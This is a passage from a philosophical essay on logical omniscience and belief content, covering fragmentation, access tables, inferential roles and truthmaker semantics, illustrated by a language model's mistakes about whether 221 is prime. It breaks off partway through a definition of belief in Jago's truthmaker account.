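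P_c[not A] = 1 − P_c[A],

P_c[A or B] = P_c[A] + P_c[B] − P_c[A and B],

P_c[A and B] ≤ P_c[A] and P_c[A and B] ≤ P_c[B].

For every obvious entailment there must be a row that respects it, but no row has to respect them all. The chain proof then fails, because the step from A₁ to A₂ may hold in one row and the step from A₂ to A₃ in another. Elga and Rayo apply this to the logician Gottlob Frege, who understood his system as well as anyone could but didn't notice that it led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Until then, no condition had brought the crucial instance of his axiom to his attention.

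Even the local condition is demanding. Suppose a poker player is attending to the sentences "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". If she gives them probabilities of 4/52 and 13/52, and gives the ace of hearts 1/52, she must at once give 16/52 to the card's being an ace or a heart. Many sensible players would have to work that out. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, complains that everybody he knows would fail to meet the condition. Elga and Rayo call their version a toy model and expect that a realistic notion of what is obvious to people would be too messy to state concisely.

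They model reasoning as a change to the table. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long, complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see that at a glance. He attends to one small part of it, then to larger and larger parts. Each time, he learns a little about how the parts fit together and updates every row of his table on that information. Eventually the sentence has a probability of 0 in every row, and he declines the bet. His decision to keep thinking can also follow the fragmented choice rule, if he thinks it likely enough that attending to the next part will teach him something.

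Egan objects that updating every row is too much to require, since updating only the row in use would explain why Watson declines. This weaker requirement suits language models better. When a model works out in one conversation that 221 is not prime, the result is in its context window, but its weights don't change. The next conversation starts without the result unless some other program carries it over.

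### An access table for a language model

The following table describes an imaginary model. Its numbers are invented credences, not measurements and not token probabilities.

| Type of prompt | Paris is the capital of France | "13 × 17 = 221" is true | "221 is not prime" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the product of two numbers | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Asks for a one-word verdict on whether a number is prime | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
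| Asks for the same verdict after written division | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Suppose the model values a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0. When a user asks for a one-word verdict, "prime" has an expected value of 0.90 and "not prime" has 0.10, so by the fragmented choice rule the model should say "prime". After written division, the values are 0.02 and 0.98, so it should say "not prime". Its credence about Paris hardly matters to this choice, but illustrates information available under every condition.

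The table also explains why checking can be worthwhile. If the model could run a short program that always gives the right verdict, running it before a one-word answer would raise the expected value from 0.90 to 1. The check would therefore be worthwhile if the effort of running it reduced that value by less than 0.10. On the standard theory, the model is already certain that 221 is not prime, so the check, like Watson's note, would have no value.

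Describing the model as "confused about 221" leaves out when it makes the mistake. Elga and Rayo make this point with a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Saying that she believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't would describe a witness with the opposite pattern equally well. An access table distinguishes the two witnesses, and it would also distinguish our model from one that failed only when it wrote out the division.

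Two of the columns have to be about sentences. The content that 221 is not prime is the set of all worlds, so its probability is 1 in every row, however the belief state is divided. The table can represent the mistake only by using the metalinguistic reply, so it also has that reply's difficulties about what a competent speaker understands.

Each row is also still closed under entailment. Suppose that, when asked for a one-word verdict, the model has a credence of 0.90 in the general link between true multiplications and sentences of the form "*c* is not prime". By the laws of probability, its credence that both this link and "13 × 17 = 221" are true is at least

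0.20 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.10.

Together they entail that 221 is not prime, so the model's credence in that must also be at least 0.10, which is the number in the table. If we changed the 0.20 to 0.98, the 0.10 would have to rise to at least 0.88, and the model should get the answer right. So the table can represent the error only if the multiplication or the link is unavailable when the model gives its one-word answer.

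### How finely to divide the conditions

We can sort prompts so finely that every exact wording gets its own row in the table. If we then choose credences for each row that make the model's actual answer the best one, the table will fit perfectly, but it would fit just as well if someone had chosen each answer by tossing a coin. Egan notes that some way of pairing information with situations will always match what a subject does. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that a table with very fine conditions might be no more than a list of dispositions, and they cite Aaron Norby, Daniel Hoek, and Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum for this worry.

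In *Against fragmentation*, Norby presents a dilemma about what makes a fragment active. A fragmentationist might propose a law: if you believe P, you will act as if P is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. If a fragment is active just when its beliefs guide what you do, the law reduces to the claim that you act as if P is true when you act as if P is true. If psychologists instead discover the actual conditions for activation, those conditions explain what you do. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". Norby thinks that once we know about such cues, we have no further use for fragments. He adds that memories in one psychological system can respond to different cues, so fragments would not match the divisions that psychologists have found.

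Elga and Rayo answer that the conditions should be fine enough to capture as much of a subject's rational behaviour as possible, and coarse enough to describe it systematically. They don't require rows to match parts of the mind, just as ordinary decision theory doesn't require credences to be numbers written in the brain. This answer is sensible, and it suggests a test for language models. We could fill in the three rows from the model's answers about 221 and some similar numbers, then predict its answers about 323 (17 × 19) and 391 (17 × 23) in wordings we hadn't used. The three-row table makes predictions that might be wrong, whereas a table with a row for each wording makes none, because a new wording has no row. For the same reason, the finer table fails Lederman and Mahowald's requirement that we be able to specify the circumstances independently.

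Norby could still ask why the rows should count as belief states. The best answer is that a row implies more than a list of cues does, because the believer should be able to combine any two pieces of information in the same row. This prediction is substantive, and it may well be false.

Norby also argues that fragmentation fails to distinguish belief from acceptance. To keep a conversation moving, you can go along with a friend's remark about "the man with the gold tooth" and act for a while as if the tooth were gold, even if you know it isn't. A model that plays a pupil who thinks 221 is prime does much the same. If acting as if P in some circumstances were enough for believing P, the model would believe that 221 is prime. Elga and Rayo can avoid this result because they consider the whole table, and a single row about a role-play would not predict enough of the behaviour we expect of a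 believer. But they offer this only as a heuristic, and it does not definitely settle whether a model that calls 221 prime in half its conversations believes it.

### When the premises are in the same row

Bjerring and Tang accept for the sake of argument that minds are fragmented and that ignorance of mathematics is ignorance about sentences. They argue that these two assumptions together still attribute far too much knowledge to ordinary believers.

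The closure problem about sentences also arises within each belief state. Suppose that in one state someone understands a few premises, knows that they express truths, and knows some simple rules, for instance that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" express truths, so does "B". Every line that follows from the premises by those rules expresses a truth in every world in that state. So in that state the person knows that the conclusion expresses a truth, however long the proof is.

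Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to yield extremely complicated conclusions. Bjerring and Tang call this problem *local omniscience*.

We could avoid the problem by saying that the premises and the rules are never in the same belief state, but minds would then have to be extremely fragmented. We could not predict even the simple inferences that fragmentation was supposed to allow. For example, we could not predict that someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, will conclude that it has many fountains.

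Another response is to distinguish knowing a rule in general from recognising its instances. Students of logic often fail to see that a long formula is an instance of a rule they know. Bjerring and Tang reply that students usually fail because they haven't grasped the formula's structure, whereas the believer described in the argument understands every premise.

Elga and Rayo could also appeal to salience, since their local condition covers only sentences that the believer is attending to. Bjerring and Tang answer with an example in which the believer is attending to every part. The believer infers "S₁ and S₂" from S₁ and S₂, and the next step is to infer "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)" from S₂ and that conjunction. It is hard to see why a slightly longer sentence built from the same parts would not be salient too.

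The local coherence condition doesn't require any row to contain a general rule, so the argument depends on believers knowing rules in general form. Bjerring and Tang point out that first-year logic students do know rules in this form. Chess raises the same difficulty. Schwarz (2004) observed on his blog that the rules and the position of the pieces together entail which move is better. If separate compartments are the only explanation for missing the better move, a player who misses it must have failed to combine the rules with the position, even while looking at the board.

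Language models make this problem harder to avoid, because a user can put all the premises into one prompt. Someone could state Lean's basic principles and rules, add the necessary definitions, and ask whether the Riemann hypothesis follows. Even a strong model has to work through many steps to find a long proof, but if everything in the prompt belonged to one row, the model would know the answer immediately. A fragmentationist may reply that text in the context window is not always available to the model, which may attend to one part and miss another. That may be true, but then the rows must be finer than prompts, and the more finely we divide them, the less the table predicts, until it merely records the model's answers.

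### Storing, retrieving and converting information

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains limited access without dividing the belief state. It starts from Stalnaker's example of a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together, the components carry the information about whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does depends on that information. If an engineer adds a component that compares the two results, the machine can report whether the sum is odd or even.

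The paper then describes a machine that tests whether one formula entails another by applying a rule repeatedly within a time limit. It may find that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, but run out of time before it gets from s₁ to s₃. Bjerring and Tang say fragmentation can't accommodate this ordinary kind of failure. On the paper's definition, a system has access to information, for a certain kind of behaviour and under certain conditions, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information. Access to some premises therefore need not bring access to everything they entail.

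The same approach leads to an objection to Lewis's own example. In one of his belief states, Nassau Street runs east–west and the railway is parallel to it. By closure, the railway does not run north–south in that state, so there should be situations in which Lewis would say so. But perhaps there were none, because he had never drawn the conclusion. Egan's version of the story avoids this difficulty only if Lewis, standing on the street, would have said that the railway ran east–west. We can't tell from his three beliefs whether he would have.

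This account suits language models well. A model that must answer in one word can do only limited computation to connect 221 with its factors, while a model that writes out the division can do more. But the paper offers a framework and some simple machines, not a finished theory of belief. It acknowledges that explaining any actual mind would require evidence about how that mind processes representations, and that it has no general principle for moving from claims about access to claims about belief. It also retains something like the metalinguistic reply. On Dretske's conception, nothing can carry distinctive information about a necessary truth, such as that the sum of 1571 and 1591 is even. The paper therefore appeals to the information that the sum of the machine's *current inputs* is even, which could have been false because the inputs could have been different.

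Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, a blog post from July 2026, agrees that access is the problem but thinks fragmentation is too crude a description of it. He had explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For a two-digit number with digits *a* and *b*, the number is

10*a* + *b* = 9*a* + (*a* + *b*),

and 9*a* is always divisible by 3, so the number and *a* + *b* leave the same remainder. His daughter knew every step already, including what the words and numerals meant. The explanation helped her to put together what she knew.

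Schwarz observes that people can usually combine two or three facts and act on the result, but may fail with seven or eight. None of the fragmentation models he knows accounts for this. Closure combines all the facts within one state, however many there are, while facts in separate states may not be combined even if there are only two. He compares a mind to a database that stores a lot of information in various formats. A task may need some of it in a particular format, and retrieval may fail because the conversion is too hard or the database is poorly indexed. A good theory would describe this without assuming a particular mental architecture, and Schwarz isn't sure such a theory is possible.

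His description fits the 221 error better than the access table does. A model can easily produce 221 from 13 and 17, but to answer whether 221 is prime, it has to work backwards and find factors that nobody has mentioned. We don't need to suppose that it doubts the multiplication or misunderstands "prime". If the difficulty is one of conversion, the model should make more mistakes when the factors are harder to find, which we could test.

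Someone who accepts possible-worlds contents can welcome this diagnosis, since information in two formats may still be the same information. But the choice between dividing the belief state and dividing its contents then seems less important. In a note, Elga and Rayo say we can treat a proposition under a mode of presentation as a proposition paired with a condition for access to it. They think such pairs could serve the same purpose as access tables, and they see no theoretical significance in whether we attach the condition to the content or to the believing. However, "13 × 17 = 221" and "221 is not prime" are true in the same set of worlds, so only the condition, the format or the mode of presentation can explain why a model gets one right and the other wrong.

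## Contents individuated by their psychological role

In the Superman comics, the reporter Lois Lane works alongside Clark Kent without knowing that he is Superman. She believes that Superman can fly and would deny that Clark Kent can. Since they are the same man, "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" are true in the same possible worlds. If contents are sets of worlds, Lois accepts and rejects the same content. Frege raised this puzzle in 1892 with two names for Venus. He answered that a name has a *sense* as well as a bearer. The sense is a mode of presentation of the bearer, and it is part of what someone believes when they use the name. Lois thinks of one man in two ways, so on Frege's view her beliefs about him can have different contents.

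### What a belief has to explain

Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, argues that the puzzle is about belief itself, not just the verb "believes". How belief reports work is a question for linguistics, and our intuitions about them are a poor guide to belief. But beliefs also have to explain what people do and feel, however they are reported.

In Heck's example, a man called Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. Fred admired Twain's books but isn't much affected. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and Fred is distraught, because Clemens was his eccentric neighbour. Fred doesn't know that "Mark Twain" was Clemens's pen name. The natural explanation for his distress is that he has just come to believe that Clemens has died. That explanation fails if he already formed the same belief when he read the obituary.

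Someone who thinks Fred had only one belief about the death must find some other change in him. Perhaps he learnt from the grocer that his neighbour had died. But they must then explain why he didn't conclude this earlier. He already believed that Clemens was his neighbour, so on this view he had both premises he needed when he put down the newspaper. The same problem arises for a metalinguistic reply, on which Fred learnt that the person named "Sam Clemens" had died. He already knew that Clemens had that name, which on this view amounts to knowing that Twain had it, and he knew that Twain had died.

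Fragmentation doesn't obviously help either. Fred can keep firmly in mind that Twain has died while he wonders whether Clemens has. It would also be irrational for him to conclude from the obituary that his neighbour was dead, so he isn't merely failing to put two pieces of information together.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor once proposed a more drastic solution, which was to treat people like Fred as exceptions to psychological laws. Heck replies with an example. Looking out of a study window, Heck saw a cat that resembled Joe, Heck's own indoor cat, and realised after a minute or two that it was Joe, who had escaped. We recognise people and things in this way all the time, and a psychology that couldn't explain it would be missing a large part of human thought. According to Heck, Fodor has since abandoned the proposal.

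So Fred has two beliefs, but a set of worlds provides only one content for them. Saying that the two beliefs have different contents is a further step, which Heck, surprisingly, doesn't take.

### An inner sentence, a role or a notion

If contents depend on the thinker's psychology, we need a test for when two beliefs have the same content. A first test comes from Fodor's hypothesis of a *language of thought*, an inner code in which the mind stores and manipulates sentences. On theories of this kind, as Stich describes them in *A Content Theory of Belief*, to believe something is to have a sentence stored in the brain in a way that makes it interact with perceptions, desires and other beliefs as a belief should. Two beliefs count as the same if they involve the same inner sentence.

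The beliefs that 13 × 17 = 221 and that 221 is not prime would almost certainly differ on this test, since one inner sentence has parts that stand for 13 and 17 and the other doesn't. But the test is hard to apply to a language model, because its activations may contain nothing that resembles a sentence, even though its text is made of sentences. Using the test to compare two believers is even harder. Heck sees no reason to suppose that the same inner sentence expresses the same thing in different people, or even that "same inner sentence" makes sense across people. Fodor reserved the word "content" for what inner sentences represent, so in his usage the test separates beliefs rather than contents.

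The second test is based on what a representation does. In *inferential-role* (or conceptual-role) theories, a representation's meaning is its role in the thinker's perception, thought and decisions. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) gives "and" as an example. Someone means "and" by a symbol if they find it compelling to infer "p and q" from p together with q, and to infer p from "p and q". Most words have no such tidy rules. Block observes that people learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" by learning to use the words together to solve problems, not from definitions in other terms.

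On this test, two beliefs have the same content if the same considerations lead to them and the same conclusions follow from them. From "13 × 17 = 221" a model might infer that 221 ÷ 13 = 17. From "221 is not prime" it might infer that it needs another number for an encryption exercise. These roles differ, so the two beliefs have different contents. "221 is prime" and "221 is a prime number" have nearly the same role for anyone who speaks English. "221 is not prime" and "221 n'est pas premier" also have nearly the same role for someone who reasons equally well in both languages, so the theory avoids the translation problem that the metalinguistic reply faced.

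A role has to consist of the inferences a thinker would really make. Block mentions a version by Hartry Field based on conditional probability. In a simple form of that idea, sentences A and B have the same role for a thinker if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every sentence C.

If P obeys the laws of probability, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 given any possible C, so the test would count the two beliefs about 221 as the same. The test distinguishes them only if P represents the thinker's actual, imperfect expectations.

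Brian Loar distinguished *psychological content* from *social content* to make room for roles of this kind. Heck quotes his definition of psychological content as "whatever individuates beliefs and other propositional attitudes in commonsense psychological explanation". Social content depends partly on how other people use the words. Stich gives an example of the difference, though not in those terms. He can't tell wallabies from other vaguely kangaroo-shaped animals, yet we would say he believes that wallabies are marsupials, in part because that is how his community uses the word. Similarly, "the model believes that 221 is prime" could correctly describe the social content of the model's answer but give little information about its psychological content, which might be closer to "221 is one of those odd numbers that nothing obvious divides". Pitt says in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*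 that Loar gave conscious experience a foundational role in psychological content, so anyone who applies the distinction to language models has to drop that part of his theory or show that models have experiences.

A third test can be drawn from Mark Crimmins and John Perry's *The Prince and the Phone Booth* (1989). They treat a belief as a particular state in someone's head whose parts are *notions* of things and *ideas* of properties. A notion is like a file that a person keeps on an object. Lois has two notions of one man and doesn't know that they are of the same man. When we report her beliefs, we tacitly indicate which notion we mean. By this test, two of a thinker's beliefs are the same if they combine the same notions and ideas in the same way. Crimmins and Perry, like Fodor, don't count a difference in notions or ideas alone as a difference in what the person believes.

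A model can also have two files for one number. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether the product of 13 and 17 is prime, but "yes" when asked whether 221 is. Both answers concern the same number and the same property, so this is a closer match for Lois's case than the original pair. We could find out how many notions of the number the model has by telling it that the product of 13 and 17 is someone's locker number, and then asking whether 221 is anyone's locker number.

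### Different beliefs with the same content

Heck accepts that Fred has two beliefs and argues that they have one content, made up of Clemens and the property of having died. What differs is how each belief connects with Fred's other beliefs. Write D for "has died", c and t for "Clemens" and "Twain", and n for "my neighbour". Compare

D(c), c = n, so D(n)

with

D(t), c = n, so D(n).

The first inference needs no extra premise, because the repeated letter guarantees that both premises concern the same man. The second needs the premise that t = c, which Fred lacks. Heck calls the link marked by the repeated letter a *formal relation* between beliefs and thinks that psychology can appeal to it directly, without Frege's senses. Frege's explanation of Fred's grief depends only on whether the senses Fred attaches to "Twain" and "Clemens" are the same or different, since swapping them would leave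 the explanation unchanged.

Defenders of possible-worlds contents can't easily borrow this solution, because it links Fred's two premises through their subjects, and a set of worlds has no subject. Heck's contents have parts, but contents with parts (structured propositions) are enough to distinguish "13 × 17 = 221" from "221 is not prime", because only the first involves 13, 17 and multiplication. We need a case like the locker number to show that contents must be individuated more psychologically than that.

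The drawback of Heck's view is that knowing the contents of someone's beliefs is no longer enough to predict what they will infer. If we learn only that Fred's friend Barney has a belief whose content is that Twain has died, we can't say whether Barney will grieve for a neighbour. Heck fairly replies that a belief affects behaviour only in combination with others. But to predict Barney's behaviour, we must still know how his beliefs connect. Keeping track of those connections seems to matter more than whether we call them part of the content, and we certainly have to keep track of them to predict a language model's answers.

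### No omniscience, but no theory of inference

All three tests avoid logical omniscience because they don't treat necessarily equivalent beliefs as the same belief. "221 is odd" and "221 is odd, and 221 is not prime" are true in the same worlds, but the second has a different content because it has extra parts and supports extra inferences. A child who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't thereby believe the Riemann hypothesis, and may have no way to represent it.

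Beliefs with these contents still satisfy a weak kind of closure. If understanding "and" partly consists in being ready to infer p from "p and q", anyone who understands the word must sometimes draw the inference. But someone can be ready to take each step of a proof when it comes up without having taken them all. Individuating contents more finely also doesn't affect the entailment-chain proof about credences.

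These theories allow a model to believe that 13 × 17 = 221 without believing that 221 is not prime, but they don't predict whether it will. They equally allow a model to believe that 2 × 2 = 4 and that 4 is prime, a mistake we would never expect of a current model. To explain why one error is more likely than the other, we need facts about the model's processing, such as how hard it is to find the factors. An inferential-role theorist might reply that those facts are part of the role. But if the model's failure to connect the two claims is part of what makes them different contents, the difference in content can't also explain the failure.

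Lois's ignorance also differs from the model's in a way that the word "role" tends to hide. Lois needs new evidence to discover that Clark Kent is Superman, because nothing she believes settles it. The model already has everything it needs to work out that 221 is not prime, and it would be rational to conclude so. Finer contents allow for both kinds of ignorance, but Frege's senses explain only Lois's.

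### Whether the environment matters

This dispute is easy to confuse with another one about content. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a liquid other than H₂O. A person and her duplicate there could be internally alike but mean different liquids by "water". If so, content depends partly on the environment.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, calls content *wide* if we individuate it by what the thinker refers to, and *narrow* if we individuate it only by how the thinker refers to it. The two can vary independently. "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" have the same wide content because they are about the same Roman, but someone who doesn't know that Cicero was Tully can believe one without believing the other. A teenager on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth can share a narrow content about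 their idol, even though they idolise different people. Narrow contents are usually better at predicting action. Someone who believes "I am in danger of being run over" will jump, but someone who believes "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" may not, even if he is Ned Block and has forgotten it.

So a person can accept fine-grained contents whether or not they think content depends on the environment. Some philosophers use inner roles to explain narrow content and a separate account of reference to explain wide content. Gilbert Harman instead lets the roles themselves include relations to the world. This dispute makes little difference to beliefs about whether 221 is prime, because 221 is not prime on Twin Earth either. The environment could matter only through the word "prime", if a model's content depends on how mathematicians use that word.

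### If every inference counts

A belief's role depends on the person's other beliefs, which leads to the best-known objection to individuating contents by role, the *holism* objection. Suppose that every inference contributes to content. Fred believes that Clemens once lived in Missouri, so he can draw conclusions about Clemens that another neighbour can't. Their beliefs about Clemens then have different roles and therefore different contents. Since no two people agree about everything, it seems that no two people ever share a belief.

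Heck points out that the problem arises even for one person. We want to say that Fred would have been just as upset if he had never heard about Missouri, because he would still have believed that Clemens was his neighbour. But if every inference counts towards a belief's content, he would have had a slightly different belief that he would have put in the same words, and our explanation of his grief would not apply even to a case this similar. On the same view, a developer who retrained a language model on a single fact about Missouri might change the content of beliefs that have nothing to do with Missouri, even though the model's answers to most questions stayed the same.

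The obvious reply is that only some inferences help determine content. Block lists several proposals for which ones do: those valid by virtue of meaning alone, those that thinkers find compelling without further reasons, or those that explain the rest of a word's use. But W. V. Quine argued that there is no scientifically respectable line between truths of meaning and other truths, and nobody has drawn one that his opponents accept. The line is hard to draw even for "prime", which has a definition. Some nineteenth-century mathematicians counted 1 as a prime, and it is unclear whether they had a different concept or had our concept and a different opinion about how to treat 1.

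Even a sharp line between the inferences that fix a content and those that don't might be in the wrong place. Heck imagines a language with two symbols for "or", both governed by the same basic rules. Someone could accept a sentence written with one symbol and hesitate over the same sentence written with the other, because it takes a short proof to show that they are equivalent. If the basic rules alone fixed content, the two sentences would have the same content, even though the thinker has two beliefs. Adding inferences until the beliefs have different contents moves us back toward holism. It is hard to see how any fixed selection of inferences could distinguish all of one thinker's beliefs and still let different thinkers share contents.

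Mistakes are also a problem for this approach, because a thinker's actual inferences include bad ones. Block, drawing on Saul Kripke, considers someone who says that 57 + 65 = 5. This person may be wrong about addition, or right about another function that matches addition except that it gives 5 for these two numbers. A model that outputs "221 is prime" could likewise be wrong about which numbers are prime, or right about a property that 221 shares with all the primes. A natural test is whether the model would retract the answer. If it outputs "sorry, 221 is 13 × 17", it is treating its first answer as an error by its own standard. Some philosophers doubt that dispositions to correct oneself settle the matter, since two people who meant different functions might have all the same dispositions. Block concludes that the role approach is more a framework than a theory, because its supporters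 don't agree on which roles matter or how to idealise away the errors. He doesn't think this refutes it, and many useful philosophical theories are just as sketchy.

Another reply is that two people may never have exactly the same content, but their contents can be similar enough for one explanation to cover both people. Anyone who gives this reply has to say how much similarity is enough.

### Similar to whom?

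According to Stich, there is no general answer. When you say "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury", you act out saying that lead floats on mercury, and you claim that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally cause you to say this. How similar the two states must be, and in what respect, depends on the conversation.

Stich distinguishes three kinds of similarity between beliefs. Two beliefs may interact in similar ways with perception, inference and action, sit among similar other beliefs, or refer to the same things. Beliefs can be similar in one of these ways but not in another. A child called Alice can recite E = mc² but knows no physics. Quiz show producers wondering whether she might win the grand prize will naturally say she knows that E = mc². In a story about solving a physics problem, we would deny that she even believes it. Mrs. T, an elderly woman who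 is losing her memory, still says that President McKinley was assassinated, but by the end she no longer knows what an assassination is or whether McKinley is dead. Stich thinks her belief gradually stops being the belief that McKinley was assassinated, with no exact moment at which it changes. Yet suppose we tell her to press a red button if he was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. If she runs to the red one to save her husband from electric shocks, it is hard to resist saying that she believes McKinley was assassinated.

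Context determines how alike two things must be to count as similar. Stich uses this point to answer the objection that similarity is too vague for belief reports, which are often exact. In his example, a visitor who calls two portraits similar may mean very little by it, but if an expert compares a Rembrandt with a forgery under a microscope and calls them similar, a missing earring would make her remark false.

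If Stich is right, two people could give opposite reports about the same model without either being mistaken. An examiner who asks only for the factors of 221 may say that the model knows 221 is composite, because it writes "13 × 17" on request. An engineer who needs it to reject composite numbers may say that it doesn't. Heck's separation of belief from belief reports offers a way to resist the further conclusion that the model's states themselves depend on anyone's interests. Reports can vary with context while the states keep the same roles. Still, it seems to follow that no sentence is the only correct label for such a state, and that a careful description would list what the model does with the claim instead of relying on "believes that".

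### Roles inside a language model

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't have contents at all. Their example is an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages and learns to use "coconut" correctly, but couldn't pick out a coconut. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that Bender and Koller assume meaning comes from reference. We understand "perpetual motion machine", although there can't be one. We also understand "postage stamp" well enough to cope with stamps that are made of glass or exist only online, because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. On their view, reference is one optional part of a concept's role.

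It follows that to find out what a model means, one has to look at how its internal states relate to one another. Nobody can tell this from its architecture, its training data or the fact that it learnt by predicting words. A state means "and" only if it combines with states for "true" and "false" in the right way. Likewise, a state means "prime" only if it combines properly with states for numbers, factors and division. A model could learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity shapes them.

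Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that models acquire some of these relations. One model trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, in which orange lies nearer to red than to blue. Researchers have also translated words between languages by aligning the representations learnt for each language, without being told which words matched. This is good evidence that models have something like our concepts, but weaker evidence about particular beliefs, because knowing that "prime" lies near "factor" doesn't tell us what the model will infer from "221 is prime". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes "prime number" among the concepts that get their meaning from relations to other concepts. It also describes a different reply from Mandelkern and Linzen, that models may inherit reference from the community whose words they learn, as we can refer to the Andromeda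 galaxy without having been near it. The two replies are compatible if we keep Loar's distinction. The community could supply the social content of a model's words, while their psychological content would depend on what the model does with them.

Chalmers divides the principles that theories use to assign content into two broad kinds. According to *information* principles, a state represents something if it correlates with that thing under suitable conditions, as certain neurons in the visual system fire in response to edges. According to *use* principles, a state represents something if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. He says information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition. Use principles work better for those concepts but often don't fully determine what a state represents, so many theories now combine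 the two.

No state can carry distinctive information about a necessary truth, so the content of a belief about 221 depends much more on how the model uses the state than on what the state correlates with. A state might correlate with whether the number in the current prompt is prime, which would help show that it has to do with primes at all. But only its effects could show whether it serves as a judgement about the number's factors or as a cue for the word "yes".

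Those effects may depend on the prompt. Chalmers mentions that after researchers edit a fact inside a model, the change can be fragile, and that the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. He suggests that a model whose verdict varies with the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls *in-between believing*, where a person may lack a definite belief but have beliefs relative to a context. His suggestion assumes that the judgements have the same content, which we can't take for granted on an inferential-role theory. If a prompt changes what the model infers from "221 is prime", it might change what the sentence means to the model, and then different answers under different prompts wouldn't conflict.

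Block's account of roles suggests one way to keep a single content. A role includes the effects a thought *would* have in other circumstances as well as those it does have. Someone who guesses whether a number is prime when rushed, but divides when given a pencil, has one concept of a prime, whose role covers both situations. A model's weights stay the same between conversations, so we could likewise treat everything it would do with "prime" across all prompts as one large role. But every inference would then help determine the content again, and a slightly retrained model would have a new content throughout.

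We could instead assign contents separately for each conversation. Then "prime" might mean one thing when the model writes out the division and another when it answers in one word, and neither answer would be wrong. That is hard to accept if the model gives the textbook definition in both conversations when asked.

It seems better to check which inferences the model still makes when the prompt changes. Suppose the model that has just called 221 prime also says that 221 has no factors except 1 and itself, and gives up its answer as soon as someone shows it 13 × 17. It has then kept the connections that matter most to being prime, and it has an ordinary false belief. Suppose instead that it goes on calling 221 prime after agreeing that 13 divides it, and does the same for most odd numbers that don't end in 5. The word "prime" would then have a different role in its reasoning, and the usual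 report of its belief would mislead anyone who relied on it to choose a prime. Many cases will fall between these two, with the model keeping some of the connections under some prompts, and role theories give no agreed way to count contents in those cases.

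## Fine-grained contents defined without psychology

Inferential roles vary from thinker to thinker, which makes it hard to count contents on role theories. But contents can be finer than sets of worlds without depending on any thinker. "The file is in `src`" and "The file is in `src`, and the tests either pass or don't" are true in the same possible worlds, yet only the longer sentence is about the tests. This would be true even if nobody had ever thought about files or tests. Philosophers call contents *hyperintensional* if they can differ while being true in exactly the same worlds. Psychologically individuated contents are only one kind of hyperintensional content.

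An example in Jago's *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics* (2024) suggests why someone might want the other kinds. Anna is describing her eye trouble to Cath, an ophthalmologist. Anna lacks the concept of an ophthalmologist and thinks of Cath as the hospital doctor who knows about eyes. We can still say that Anna believes Cath is an ophthalmologist, "although she wouldn't put it like that", and this belief explains why she is talking to Cath. If so, the content of a belief doesn't have to match the concepts the believer uses.

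Four accounts define such contents, and they treat "221 = 13 × 17" and "221 is composite" quite differently. (A composite number is a product of two smaller whole numbers, so 221 is composite just in case it is not prime.)

### Contents built from objects and properties

A *structured proposition* is made up of the things that the words in a sentence stand for, in a certain order. We can write the two contents as lists:

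"221 = 13 × 17": ⟨identity, 221, ⟨multiplication, 13, 17⟩⟩

"221 is composite": ⟨being composite, 221⟩

The lists differ, so the contents differ, and a model can believe one without the other. But the definition also doesn't guarantee that someone who believes "P and Q" believes P. Any closure principle has to be added as a separate rule.

Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, thinks we need at least the rule for "and", since anyone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped surely believes that tigers are. But the structure of the contents doesn't determine which other rules to add, such as whether everyone who believes "P or Q" automatically believes "Q or P". Someone who believes that it is 8:30 pm also seems to believe that it is evening, but no simple rearrangement of the first content's parts produces the second.

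The main difficulty for structured propositions is Frege's puzzle. A structured proposition contains the object, not its name, so "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" both express ⟨being able to fly, Clark Kent⟩. Numbers have the same problem, since "221" and the Roman numeral "CCXXI" stand for one number. We could replace the number with a mode of presentation, but then the content would depend on how the thinker represents the number, which is a matter of psychology. Or we could follow Heck and leave the content alone, but then we would still need psychology to explain the difference, because Heck explains it by how the model's beliefs connect.

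### Contents as sets of truthmakers

The philosopher Kit Fine's *truthmaker semantics* starts with states, which are usually much smaller than worlds. Let *f* be the state of the file's being in `src` and *t* the state of the tests' passing. Their fusion, *f* + *t*, is a larger state that has both as parts. The content of a sentence is the set of states that make it true and are wholly relevant to its truth. So *f* belongs to the content of "The file is in `src`", but *f* + *t* doesn't, because it includes the tests' passing, which is irrelevant. The truthmaker for "The file is in `src` and the tests pass" is *f* + *t*. The truthmakers for "The file is in `src` or the tests pass" include both *f* and *t*.

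Jago uses these contents to define belief. A believer's total belief state is a set of states D, and the believer believes a content P if and only if

- every state in P is part of some state in D, and
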